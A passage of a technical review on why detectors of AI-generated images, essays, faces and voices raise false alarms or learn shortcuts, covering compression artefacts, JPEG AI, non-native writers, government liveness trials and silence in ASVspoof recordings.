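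The repair does not remove shortcuts that make a detector call an image fake. The repaired DMID still scores genuine photographs as more fake after they are enlarged, because enlargement was a sign of the fakes in its training data. A "fake" feature may also encode the absence of something common in the training photographs, which would preserve the old shortcut in another form. Rajan and Lee saw signs of this when they applied the constraint to the whole network from the start. Accuracy on genuine images fell, so they retrain only the last layer. Under this approach, a detector also treats an image as genuine by default if it comes from a family of generators whose traces the detector has never learned.

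### Matching formats without creating new differences

Saving all images in one format is simpler, but it equalises only the last compression step. This is true even of the careful version that *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes, in which every image goes through the same software with identical quantisation tables. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a photograph that was already a JPEG has then been compressed twice and a PNG fake only once, which leaves different traces. Random JPEG compression during training has the same weakness, because it makes the two classes overlap more without making them equal.

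Kuturin and colleagues had a variant of this problem with their marketplace photographs. Conversion to WebP had erased the block grid that earlier JPEG compression left in the photographs, while their fakes were still JPEGs with an intact grid. Saving every image as JPEG again would have given only the fakes two aligned layers of compression, which a detector could have used as a new shortcut.

Datasets with mismatched compression were still in use in 2026. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a test set of faces in which all the photographs share one quantisation table and all the fakes share another, so a program could separate them from the tables alone. One detector had an AUC of 0.9961 on this set, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of that score comes from compression.

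*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments, following an older setup. As a check, it retrained its detector on PNG files only, and the retrained detector still performed well on PNG and on two levels of JPEG. The method can therefore work without the format shortcut, but the detector in the main experiments may still have used it, because the check tested a different trained model. Finding out would require testing the original detector on uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes.

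## Genuine photographs and essays flagged as machine-made

Detectors that learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph mostly let fakes through. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which a detector flags a genuine photograph or essay as machine-made. A false alarm alone does not mean the detector scored a fake above a genuine item, and many tests of the detectors people now use count only verdicts, without comparing scores.

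### News photographs from the Iran war

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 genuine images related to the war from sources such as Reuters, The New York Times and Google Earth. They had chatbots edit each image twice, once lightly (better lighting, a blurred background) and once heavily enough to change its meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. They used the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a likelihood of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

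| Detector | Genuine images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The two published figures for Hive's heavy edits, nine images and 73.33%, are inconsistent. Overall, the detectors flagged genuine images in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%).

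Fifteen images are too few for precise rates. A detector that wrongly flags a tenth of all news photographs would still pass all 15 about one time in five, so the clean records of Hive and Sightengine are weak evidence that their false-alarm rates are low. ScamAI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Differences in threshold probably explain part of the spread, since Hive and Sightengine also missed more heavy edits than the other tools. But AI or Not caught every heavy edit and raised only one false alarm.

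These verdicts include false alarms, but they do not show that the detectors generally score fakes higher. ScamAI rejected six genuine images and accepted three heavily edited ones, so at least 18 of the 225 possible pairs of a genuine and an edited image (8%) were in the wrong order. It accepted nine genuine images and rejected 12 heavily edited ones, so at least 48% of pairs were in the right order. The figure was at least 74% for ZeroGPT and at least 93% for AI or Not.

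All three companies whose tools raised false alarms pointed to image quality. ScamAI's co-founder said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive mentioned resizing, compression, and the blur, high contrast and unusual lighting common in pictures from conflict zones. If they are right, these tools behave like Setting A in the worked example, where low quality counts against an item. Blachez and colleagues did not test this explanation, as that would have required running the same photograph at several sizes and compression levels.

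Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. In response, social media users shared a Hive result that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some claimed this proved he was dead. Other footage of the café confirmed that the video was real. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly.

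### Thirty-six detectors and 21 genuine images

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 detectors on 100 images they had chosen to be difficult. The 79 fakes include face swaps, stills from generated videos and photographs with small AI edits. The 21 genuine images are selfies, portraits and everyday shots.

Because 79 of the 100 images are fake, a program that always answers "fake" is 79% accurate. Only three of the 36 detectors were more accurate. One of them, dima806_ai_vs_real, reached 81%; it caught every fake but also flagged 19 of the 21 genuine images. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model that accepts images, flagged all 21 and was still 71% accurate. Hive flagged none of the 21, but it was only 45% accurate because it missed most of the fakes.

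Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of fakes caught, TN the genuine images passed, FP the genuine images flagged, and FN the fakes missed. A program that always answers "fake" passes no genuine images and misses no fakes, so TN and FN are both zero. Both products in the numerator are then zero, and the program's MCC counts as 0, the same as guessing.

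False alarms differed by type of detector:

| Type | Detectors | Median false alarms on 21 genuine images | Range | Median share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 5 | 0 | 0–3 | 35% |
| General vision-language models | 7 | 1 | 0–21 | 34% |
| Open-source detectors | 24 | 7.5 | 0–20 | 42% |

Many of the low false-alarm counts come from cautious thresholds. Hive caught only 30% of the fakes, but its AUC was 0.900, so it ranked most pairs of fake and genuine items correctly. Neural Defend was the clear exception. It caught 99% of the fakes with three false alarms, and its AUC was 0.979.

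This study also reports AUCs, so false alarms can be separated from inversions, and the two are largely independent. Despite its 19 false alarms, dima806_ai_vs_real had an AUC of 0.655, so genuine images usually outscored fakes. DeCLIP, an academic detector, raised no false alarms because it accepted all 100 images, but its AUC was 0.275, so the fake outscored the genuine image in about 72% of pairs.

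Ten of the 36 AUCs were below 0.5. With so few genuine images, the standard error is about 0.07, so most of the ten are consistent with guessing. DeCLIP, sadra_sdxl_face (0.282) and wvolf_vit (0.168) are clearly below chance. On this set of images, these three tended to score fakes as more genuine than the real images, though mislabelled outputs could produce the same numbers. Deshmukh and colleagues relied on each detector's documentation to identify which output means "fake", and they deliberately did not reverse the scores of any detector that fell below chance.

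The paper does not investigate the cause of the low AUCs. One possible cause is a difference in file history, since the genuine images and fakes came from different sources, and most of the images are heavily recompressed and at most 256 pixels on the longer side. Each detector was run only once, and the paper describes the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.

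### Photographs compressed by a neural network

A genuine photograph may soon carry traces of a neural network simply because of its file format. JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, uses one network to turn an image into a compact code and another to rebuild the image from that code. Engineers trained the whole system to balance file size against accuracy.

Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* that JPEG AI leaves regular peaks in an image's frequency spectrum, like those in generated images but weaker. They attribute the peaks to the decoder, which enlarges the code into a full-size picture much as an image generator does. JPEG AI therefore does to every photograph it compresses roughly what Rajan and colleagues did to make their training fakes. The standard fixes the decoder's design, so JPEG AI images from different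 manufacturers will probably share these traces.

Cannas and colleagues tested nine detectors on the photographs and fakes that the detectors' developers had used. They compressed both to between 0.12 and 2 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an ordinary uncompressed colour image. As compression increased, the scores of photographs and fakes both moved toward "fake". At 0.12 bits, all nine detectors flagged more genuine photographs than they had among the original files, and four flagged at least 96%. At 1 bit, five flagged 8% or less, but the detector NPR still flagged 97%, up from 13% of the originals.

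Poor visual quality does not explain these flags. Photographs compressed to half a bit per pixel averaged 0.99 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Some were visibly blurred at the lowest rates, but NPR flagged nearly all photographs even at rates where the loss was invisible.

When photographs and fakes were both compressed with JPEG AI, the detectors mostly lost the ability to rank them. NPR's AUC on ImageNet photographs and matching fakes fell from 0.94 to between 0.44 and 0.52, close to guessing. In practice, however, a JPEG AI photograph may be compared with a fake in another format. A version of the older CNNSpot that keeps full resolution in its first layer flagged 95% of ImageNet photographs at 0.12 bits and missed 64% of the fakes in their original format. Together, these rates mean that the fake scored as more authentic in at least 61% of such pairs. That minimum falls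 to 53% at 0.25 bits and 23% at 0.5 bits, so these rates show that fakes usually score as more authentic only under strong compression.

Ordinary JPEG compression had the opposite effect. Most detectors missed more fakes, while their false alarms stayed level or fell. At JPEG quality 65, NPR classified essentially every photograph and every fake as genuine. Its AUC also dropped to 0.34 on celebrity portraits and 0.30 on LAION photographs, although the real and fake images had received the same compression. An AUC below 0.5 means that NPR tended to score fakes as more genuine than real photographs, which it did not do under JPEG AI.

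To see whether training could help, Cannas and colleagues took a detector that had learned only from faces and retrained it with JPEG AI compression on 20% of its training images. They also made another version by fine-tuning the existing detector on JPEG AI images alone. Each cell gives the rate of false alarms, then the share of fakes missed:

| Version | Original files | 0.12 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
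|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16% / 15% | 96% / 5% | 61% / 22% | 32% / 26% |
| Retrained | 15% / 19% | 65% / 14% | 25% / 27% | 16% / 30% |
| Fine-tuned | 7% / 31% | 63% / 21% | 24% / 31% | 14% / 33% |

Retraining brought false alarms at 1 bit back to their original level, but the detector still flagged most of the strongly compressed photographs. It also missed slightly more fakes in most conditions. The original problem arose because the training data contained decoder traces only in fakes, not because the genuine examples were poor.

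### Perplexity and essays by non-native writers

Many text detectors rely on how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each token that actually comes next. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens) ]

N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. A person who writes with a small vocabulary and simple sentences can produce text with low perplexity too.

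Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as machine-made. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

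The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average rate of false alarms fell to 11.77%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, perplexity fell and the detectors flagged 56.65% of them. These figures are from the preprint, and the published ones differ slightly. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives 61.3% for the original TOEFL essays and 11.6% for the edited ones.

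The main result is a count of false alarms, but the editing experiment also implies inversions. The drop of 49 percentage points means that, averaged over the detectors, at least 49% of the essays scored as more human after ChatGPT edited them. The edited essays are only partly fake, because a person wrote the originals.

In another experiment in the same paper, ChatGPT wrote 31 college application essays, and individual detectors initially caught up to 100% of them. After ChatGPT rewrote the essays in "literary language", no detector caught more than about 13%. The same detectors flagged 61% of the genuine TOEFL essays on average, so a rewritten fake outscored a TOEFL essay in at least 53% of pairs. That figure is barely a majority, and it is inferred from verdicts on two small sets of essays written for different purposes. It also depends on the rewriting, since the detectors caught many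 of the original fakes.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2, already an old model in 2023. Their editing experiments support perplexity as the explanation but do not rule out other causes, because ChatGPT may have changed grammar and style along with vocabulary.

### Retests with newer detectors

The closest retest found a smaller gap in the same direction. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the same two sets of English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. The best of the 2023 detectors had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. But the retest covers only one detector, and its developers could have trained it on these essays, which have been public since 2023.

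Perplexity no longer explains the gap. Al Ali and colleagues confirmed with a newer language model that the TOEFL essays are more predictable: their perplexity averaged roughly 12, compared with 20 for the American essays. But Plagramme's scores barely correlated with predictability. Something else about the TOEFL essays must have triggered the false alarms, and nobody has identified it.

They also found that the link between non-native writing and low perplexity does not hold in every language. In Czech, essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native-speaking schoolchildren, probably because grammar and spelling mistakes make a text harder to predict. Out of 100 essays from each group, Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference too small to matter.

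A detector the researchers trained themselves at first seemed biased against non-native writers of Czech, accepting 52.4% of their essays as human-written and 71.6% of the native ones. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which are invisible characters that prevent line breaks. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector accepted only 42.4% of the native essays. Its training data had contained no non-breaking spaces, so it may have learned to treat any rare character as a sign of a human writer. All of these Czech comparisons measure false alarms on genuine essays.

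*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger sample of 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each paired with a version corrected by a human editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false alarm rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on how highly a language model ranks each word. Part of this range may come from the test itself, because the researchers converted every detector's output to a 0-to-1 scale and applied the same threshold of 0.5.

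The comparison within pairs is more informative because the author and content stay the same. Human editing lowered the false alarm rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. More polished English therefore does not reliably make a text look more human, although the 2023 editing experiment might suggest that it does. The study included no machine-written texts, so it can show false alarms but not inversions. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

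Results for individual detectors also depend on the test. Binoculars flagged almost none of those manuscripts, but *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that it averaged only 68.34% accuracy in a test on English essays by German and Spanish speakers. The paper's own method, DivEye, reached 82.07%. These accuracies do not measure how often a fake outscored a genuine essay.

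*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false alarm rates for two widely used commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on genuine admissions essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counts. The rates rise when "mixed" labels count too, and GPTZero's increases about tenfold if the required confidence is also lower. An applicant who submits several essays has a greater chance of at least one false alarm. These results cover applicants in general, so they do not settle whether non-native writers face a higher rate.

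Text length may also matter. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported in response to the 2023 study that its false alarm rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts below its 300-word minimum. Turnitin was reporting on its own product, and the finding covers only false alarms.

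## Face liveness checks in government trials

Researchers usually test image and text detectors on files they have collected. US government laboratories test face liveness checks more thoroughly, with hundreds of volunteers and staged attacks. These trials measure how often a system rejects genuine users and how often it accepts attacks. Because their main results count decisions to accept or reject, they are only indirect evidence of whether a system scores attacks above genuine users.

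### What a remote identity check does

People use remote identity checks to open a bank account or apply for a government service without visiting an office. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) divide these checks into three parts in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. Document validation looks for signs of forgery in a photographed driving licence or identity card. Face recognition compares a selfie with the portrait on the document. Liveness detection checks that the selfie comes from a live person present at capture, because a picture of the document's owner could match the portrait as well as the owner's own face does.

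Passive liveness detection examines an existing image or video. Active liveness detection involves the user in real time, for example by asking for a blink or a turn of the head. In its trials, the US Department of Homeland Security classifies a system as active if it runs a whole capture session with a volunteer, and as passive if it receives stored samples. Identy.io therefore competed in the active group even though its system asks for no gestures, according to the company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026).

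In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a print, a replay on a screen, a mask or a similar object in place of a live person. In an injection attack, someone feeds a fake image or video directly into the software, bypassing the camera. The international test standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, and *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the European test specification CEN/TS 18099 as its complement for injection attacks.

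The government trials provide limited evidence about AI-generated faces because their liveness tests mostly use physical fakes. A system that catches every mask and printout may still accept generated video that bypasses the camera.

### Two error rates and one threshold

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that a system refuses, and the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it accepts. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) treats BPCER as a measure of convenience and APCER as a measure of security. Both depend on the threshold, which is the authenticity score a face needs to pass. If an operator raises the threshold, the system accepts fewer attacks but refuses more genuine users. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Reducing both error rates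 requires scores that better separate genuine faces from attacks.

Ngan and colleagues compared algorithms in two ways. They measured APCER with BPCER held at 1%, which suits an automated border gate, where attacks are rare and refusals cause queues. They also measured BPCER with APCER held at 1%, which suits bank account access, where a successful fraud is expensive.

In early 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers, using about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine kinds. Results varied widely. When set to wrongly reject 1% of genuine presentations, four algorithms caught every printed or replayed photograph in the impersonation test, and one caught every silicone mask. On another kind of impersonation attack, which NIST did not disclose, the best algorithm missed 13%. To miss only 1% of those attacks,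 an algorithm had to reject at least 20% of genuine images.

Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. Many algorithms also did better on video than on a single still from the same session. But the evaluation is three years old, and it left out active systems and injection attacks.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

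Homeland Security ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025, with results in 2026. Earlier phases tested selfie matching and document validation. The liveness phase, which covered presentation attack detection (PAD), targeted impersonation fraud, such as opening an account as someone else, according to *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

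The trial included six active and 12 passive systems, 645 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision (2026), a company that took part, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers cheap attacks such as printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covers costlier attacks that need specialised equipment. For each measure, Homeland Security set a threshold that an acceptable system should meet and a stricter goal. The BPCER threshold was 5%.

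Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these counts, in which a system that met the goal also counts as meeting the threshold:

| Type | Systems | Met the BPCER threshold | Met the APCER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive systems therefore accepted enough genuine users but also too many attacks. Paravision's PAD-P9 was the exception, with a BPCER of about 0.5% and an APCER of 1.7%. By Paravision's account, the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times as high, or about 14%. Among the active systems, only Idemia's PAD-A5 met every threshold. Its BPCER was 4.8% and its APCER 3.3%, and a session took 23 seconds on average. Identy.io's PAD-A2 accepted no attacks but missed the BPCER threshold by one percentage point.

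These figures describe worst cases. Incode, another participant, says the published APCER is the rate for the single worst attack subtype within the worst class. A system that stopped every attack of three subtypes but missed 13% of a fourth would have a published APCER of 13%. Incode has an interest in this point, since its own passive system came second on APCER and still missed the threshold. BPCER seems to follow a similar rule, because Identy.io reports 3.4% on Android and about 6% on iOS, and the published figure is 6%.

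A more sophisticated attack is not necessarily harder to catch. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes a passive system that blocked every class C attack but failed to meet the APCER threshold, so it must have accepted too many of the simpler ones. In 2022, researchers testing commercial liveness services reported that some caught high-quality synthetic video but missed poor video. Both results concern which fakes pass, not how their scores compare with those of genuine users.

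### The preceding demonstration

Homeland Security's earlier trial, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, active systems passed 41% to 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, but the worst passed only 62%.

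Attack detection was generally stronger but also varied. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while one system had an error rate of 88% on screen and printout attacks, compared with a median of 2%.

Of the two passive systems that stopped every attack, one missed the benchmark for wrongly rejecting genuine users (BPCER) on all three phones, and the other, from ID R&D, missed it only on the iPhone 14, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. An APCER of zero can therefore come from scores that separate attacks from genuine users well or from a threshold so strict that it also rejects many genuine users.

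The two trials do not clearly show whether the technology improved between them, because their BPCER benchmarks differed. The demonstration required a rate below 3%, while the Rally's limit was 5%. No active system met the benchmark in the demonstration, and two of six did in the Rally. But Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* puts the lowest BPCER among the demonstration's active systems at 3.5%, which would have met the Rally's benchmark. Nine of 15 passive systems met the benchmark in the demonstration, and eight of 12 did in the Rally.

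### Older users

In the demonstration, active systems made errors on 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and on 20% of people aged 46 and over. BPCER was significantly higher for the older group in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type. Biometric Update reports no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. For any given demographic group, only one or two of the 15 passive systems showed a significant difference.

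This contrast suggests that the age gap comes mainly from the interactive session and not from how the software scores older faces, though the published results do not establish a cause. The counting rules allow for this explanation, because a session in which the system gave no answer in the demonstration counted toward BPCER but not toward APCER. Some refused users may therefore never have received a score, in which case their refusals do not show how the system would have ranked them against an attack.

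Paravision, which entered a passive system in the Rally, says Homeland Security again found higher error rates among older users for some of the active systems. Ngan and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by race or sex in the passive algorithms they tested, but their demographic analysis did not cover age. Digital Government Hub summarises a study that tested five commercial identity checks on 3,991 people and found that two treated demographic groups equitably and two did worse for some groups.

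### Genuine users in poor light

Howard and colleagues, who work for Homeland Security and the laboratory that carries out its tests, examined how passive liveness systems handle degraded selfies. In September 2024, they photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the images through nine commercial systems. The vendors had set their thresholds to refuse 1% of genuine users. Staff guided the volunteers in two lighting tests, and an app took the picture automatically in a third. A system met the benchmark if its BPCER, the rate at which it rejects genuine users, stayed below 3% on all three phones.

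| Condition | Systems that met the benchmark | Average BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Office-level light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

One system refused no users in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Google phone and 4% on the Samsung.

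To estimate the effect on a typical system, the researchers fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between vendors and phones. Low light multiplied the odds of a refusal (the probability of refusal divided by the probability of acceptance) by about four, and automatic capture multiplied them by about two. For a system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, the model predicts 5.4% in low light and 2.8% with automatic capture.

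These systems resemble Setting A of the worked example in that poor quality counts against a genuine item. This may be because the vendors trained on few dimly lit faces, but the study did not examine training data. As in the demonstration, a failure to respond counted as a refusal, so some of the dim selfies may have produced no score.

The study also included no attacks, so it cannot show whether a dim but genuine selfie scores below a well-lit fake. This matters because a genuine user and an attacker may be in different lighting.

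Howard and colleagues also point out that nearly all users of such a service are genuine, so an operator who receives complaints about refusals may lower the threshold. Doing so makes the system worse at stopping attacks in every condition, including good light.

### What the error rates reveal about ranking

The two error rates place limits on how often a system can have scored an attack above a genuine user. PAD-A5 had a BPCER of 4.8% and an APCER of 3.3%. If someone draws one genuine user and one attack at random, there are four possible outcomes:

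| Genuine user | Attack | Share of pairs | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Refused | 92.06% | Correct |
| Accepted | Accepted | 3.14% | Unknown |
| Refused | Refused | 4.64% | Unknown |
| Refused | Accepted | 0.16% | Inverted |

The last row is 0.048 × 0.033 = 0.00158, or about 16 pairs in 10,000. If the system applies one threshold to one score, the attack must have scored higher in these pairs. When the attack and the genuine user get the same verdict, either could have scored higher. The share of inverted pairs therefore lies between 0.16% and 7.94%, and the AUC between 0.92 and 0.998, so PAD-A5 ranked genuine users above attacks in most pairs.

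The calculation combines two worst cases. The attack comes from the subtype that PAD-A5 handled worst, and the genuine user probably comes from the phone on which it refused the most people. Both rates would probably be lower with ordinary users and a mix of attacks. If RIVR counted sessions without an answer as refusals, as the demonstration did, a few of the 16 pairs may involve a user who had no score.

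The limits are narrow because both error rates are low. They are much wider for the active system that refused 58.6% of genuine users in the demonstration. As an illustration, if that system accepted 3% of attacks, the genuine user would certainly score above the attack in 40% of pairs and certainly below it in 2%. In the other 58%, both would get the same verdict, nearly always a refusal, so their order would be unknown. The AUC could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.98.

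The same two error rates could come from a system that ranks well but has far too strict a threshold, or from one that scores the attack above the genuine face in up to 60% of pairs.

Error rates alone prove that attacks usually score higher than genuine users only if BPCER × APCER is more than one half. If the two rates are equal, each must be above about 71%. Even the system that refused 66% of dimly lit iPhone users would have to accept more than about 76% of attacks to meet this condition.

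A high APCER, the share of attacks accepted as genuine, can also wrongly suggest that an algorithm tends to score fakes above genuine images. In NIST's test of attacks meant to hide a person's identity, one undisclosed kind was especially difficult. When set to reject 1% of genuine images, even the best algorithm missed 62% of these attacks. But a different algorithm could miss only 1% of them while rejecting 19.1% of genuine images, so it scored the genuine image higher in at least 80% of pairs of one genuine image and one attack.

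Ngan and colleagues also plotted APCER against BPCER across all thresholds. These curves contain the same information as ROC curves, so they can give an AUC for a given algorithm and kind of attack. The headline RIVR results give only one pair of error rates for each system. That is enough to rule out that PAD-A5 or PAD-P9 generally scores fakes above genuine faces, but not enough to rule it out for a system with high error rates.

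### Scores for live and face-swapped sessions

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for one experimental system. The researchers recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers. Of these sessions, 36 were genuine and 72 used one of two public tools that replace a person's face in live video. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then made a random series of gestures. The researchers scored both parts with UCF, an existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on the output of either tool.

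While people held still, the AUC was 0.878, so the face-swapped session scored as more genuine in about 12% of pairs of one genuine and one swapped session. Averaging the scores over the gestures raised the AUC to 0.988 and reduced the share of inverted pairs to about 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.032 to 0.161. Movement seems to cause more visible errors in the swapped face, which the same detector can pick up without retraining.

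One category of gesture lowered the AUC for one of the tools from 0.910 to 0.840. The lowest AUC that Firc and colleagues mention for a single gesture is 0.643, but that group was too small to support a conclusion. All these figures are above 0.5, so even with the least useful gestures, the detector did not score fakes above genuine items overall.

The full system refused four of the 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%, and accepted two of the 72 attacks, an APCER of 2.8%. UCF's own scores over the gestures put nearly all pairs in the right order, although refusing one genuine customer in nine would seem a serious flaw in a service. The two results are not directly comparable, because the full system's verdict also depended on other checks and required users to complete every gesture in time.

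Response time also helped distinguish face-swapped sessions from genuine ones, with an AUC of 0.732 when used alone. Face-swapped sessions took longer to pass the check for all six volunteers, with a median difference of one second. Part of the delay came from the attack software and the route the video took, so the figure may not hold for other equipment. The study also excluded sessions that timed out. It is a proof of concept with two tools and six people from one broad ethnic group, and its results do not apply directly to commercial products.

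Other research uses liveness scores in a way that cannot show whether fakes score above genuine faces. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) evaluates methods that alter a photograph to make it harder to turn into a deepfake. One of its measures is the share of generated faces that a liveness system classifies as genuine with high confidence. A high share would show that the system accepts many fakes, but the measure does not include genuine faces, which might score higher still.

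Homeland Security has begun to include generated faces in its programme. It opened applications for a new round of the Rally, called RIVR-2, in September 2026, with a part on sharing deepfake data, as Newsroom America reported. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the round has harder datasets and new deepfake tests, and that the department plans to publish results under vendors' names in the following round.

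## Liveness training data: silence in recordings and synthetic faces labelled as live

The government trials test finished products, not the data used to train them. Researchers can examine public datasets, and two of these, one of speech and one of faces, give verifiers misleading examples of how a live person sounds or looks.

### Silence at the ends of recordings

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for software that distinguishes genuine speech from fakes. Such software can protect services that recognise customers by voice. The 2019 dataset combines recordings of people with fakes from text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud, and voice conversion systems, which make one speaker sound like another.

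Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Engineers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech systems, because arbitrary pauses make training harder, so the systems produce speech with little silence around it. In the test portion of the dataset, the median silence before the first word is 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes, according to Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*

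Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER). They set the threshold so that the share of genuine recordings the detector rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts, and that share is the EER. Guessing gives 50%. By the same calculation as for the face checks, an EER of e means that at least e² of all genuine–fake pairs are in the wrong order and at least (1 − e)² are in the right order.

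Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. The network's EER on the 2019 test set was 15.1%, so it ranked at least 72% of pairs of genuine and fake recordings correctly without any information about the voice. On data from the 2021 challenge, its EER was 19.9% in one track and 17.4% in another.

They then trained three larger networks on the sound itself. Each network had one version that received whole recordings, one that received random slices of 2.4 seconds, which often miss the silence at the ends, and one that received whole recordings with the end silences trimmed off:

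| Network | EER, whole recordings | EER, random slices | EER, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% |
| CNN | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three models did worse than the small network given only the length of the silence. When the researchers trained an LSTM on whole recordings and trimmed only the test recordings, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. The EER of RawNet2, an official baseline system for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they trained it on trimmed recordings.

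Trimming the silence from real recordings also removes faint room and microphone noise, which a speech synthesiser may not imitate well and which Müller and colleagues accept as legitimate evidence. The rise in error after trimming therefore reflects the loss of this evidence as well as the loss of the shortcut. Only the single-number network isolates the effect of duration.

None of these results shows that verifiers generally score fakes above genuine items. Even with an EER of 35.32%, the fake could score higher in anywhere from 12% to 58% of fake-genuine pairs.

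### A dataset where the fakes have more silence

Fakes would outscore genuine recordings in most pairs only if the link between silence and authenticity reversed. It does reverse in the In-the-Wild dataset, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources. Elabid and Arar report a median opening silence of 0.00 seconds for its genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for its fakes.

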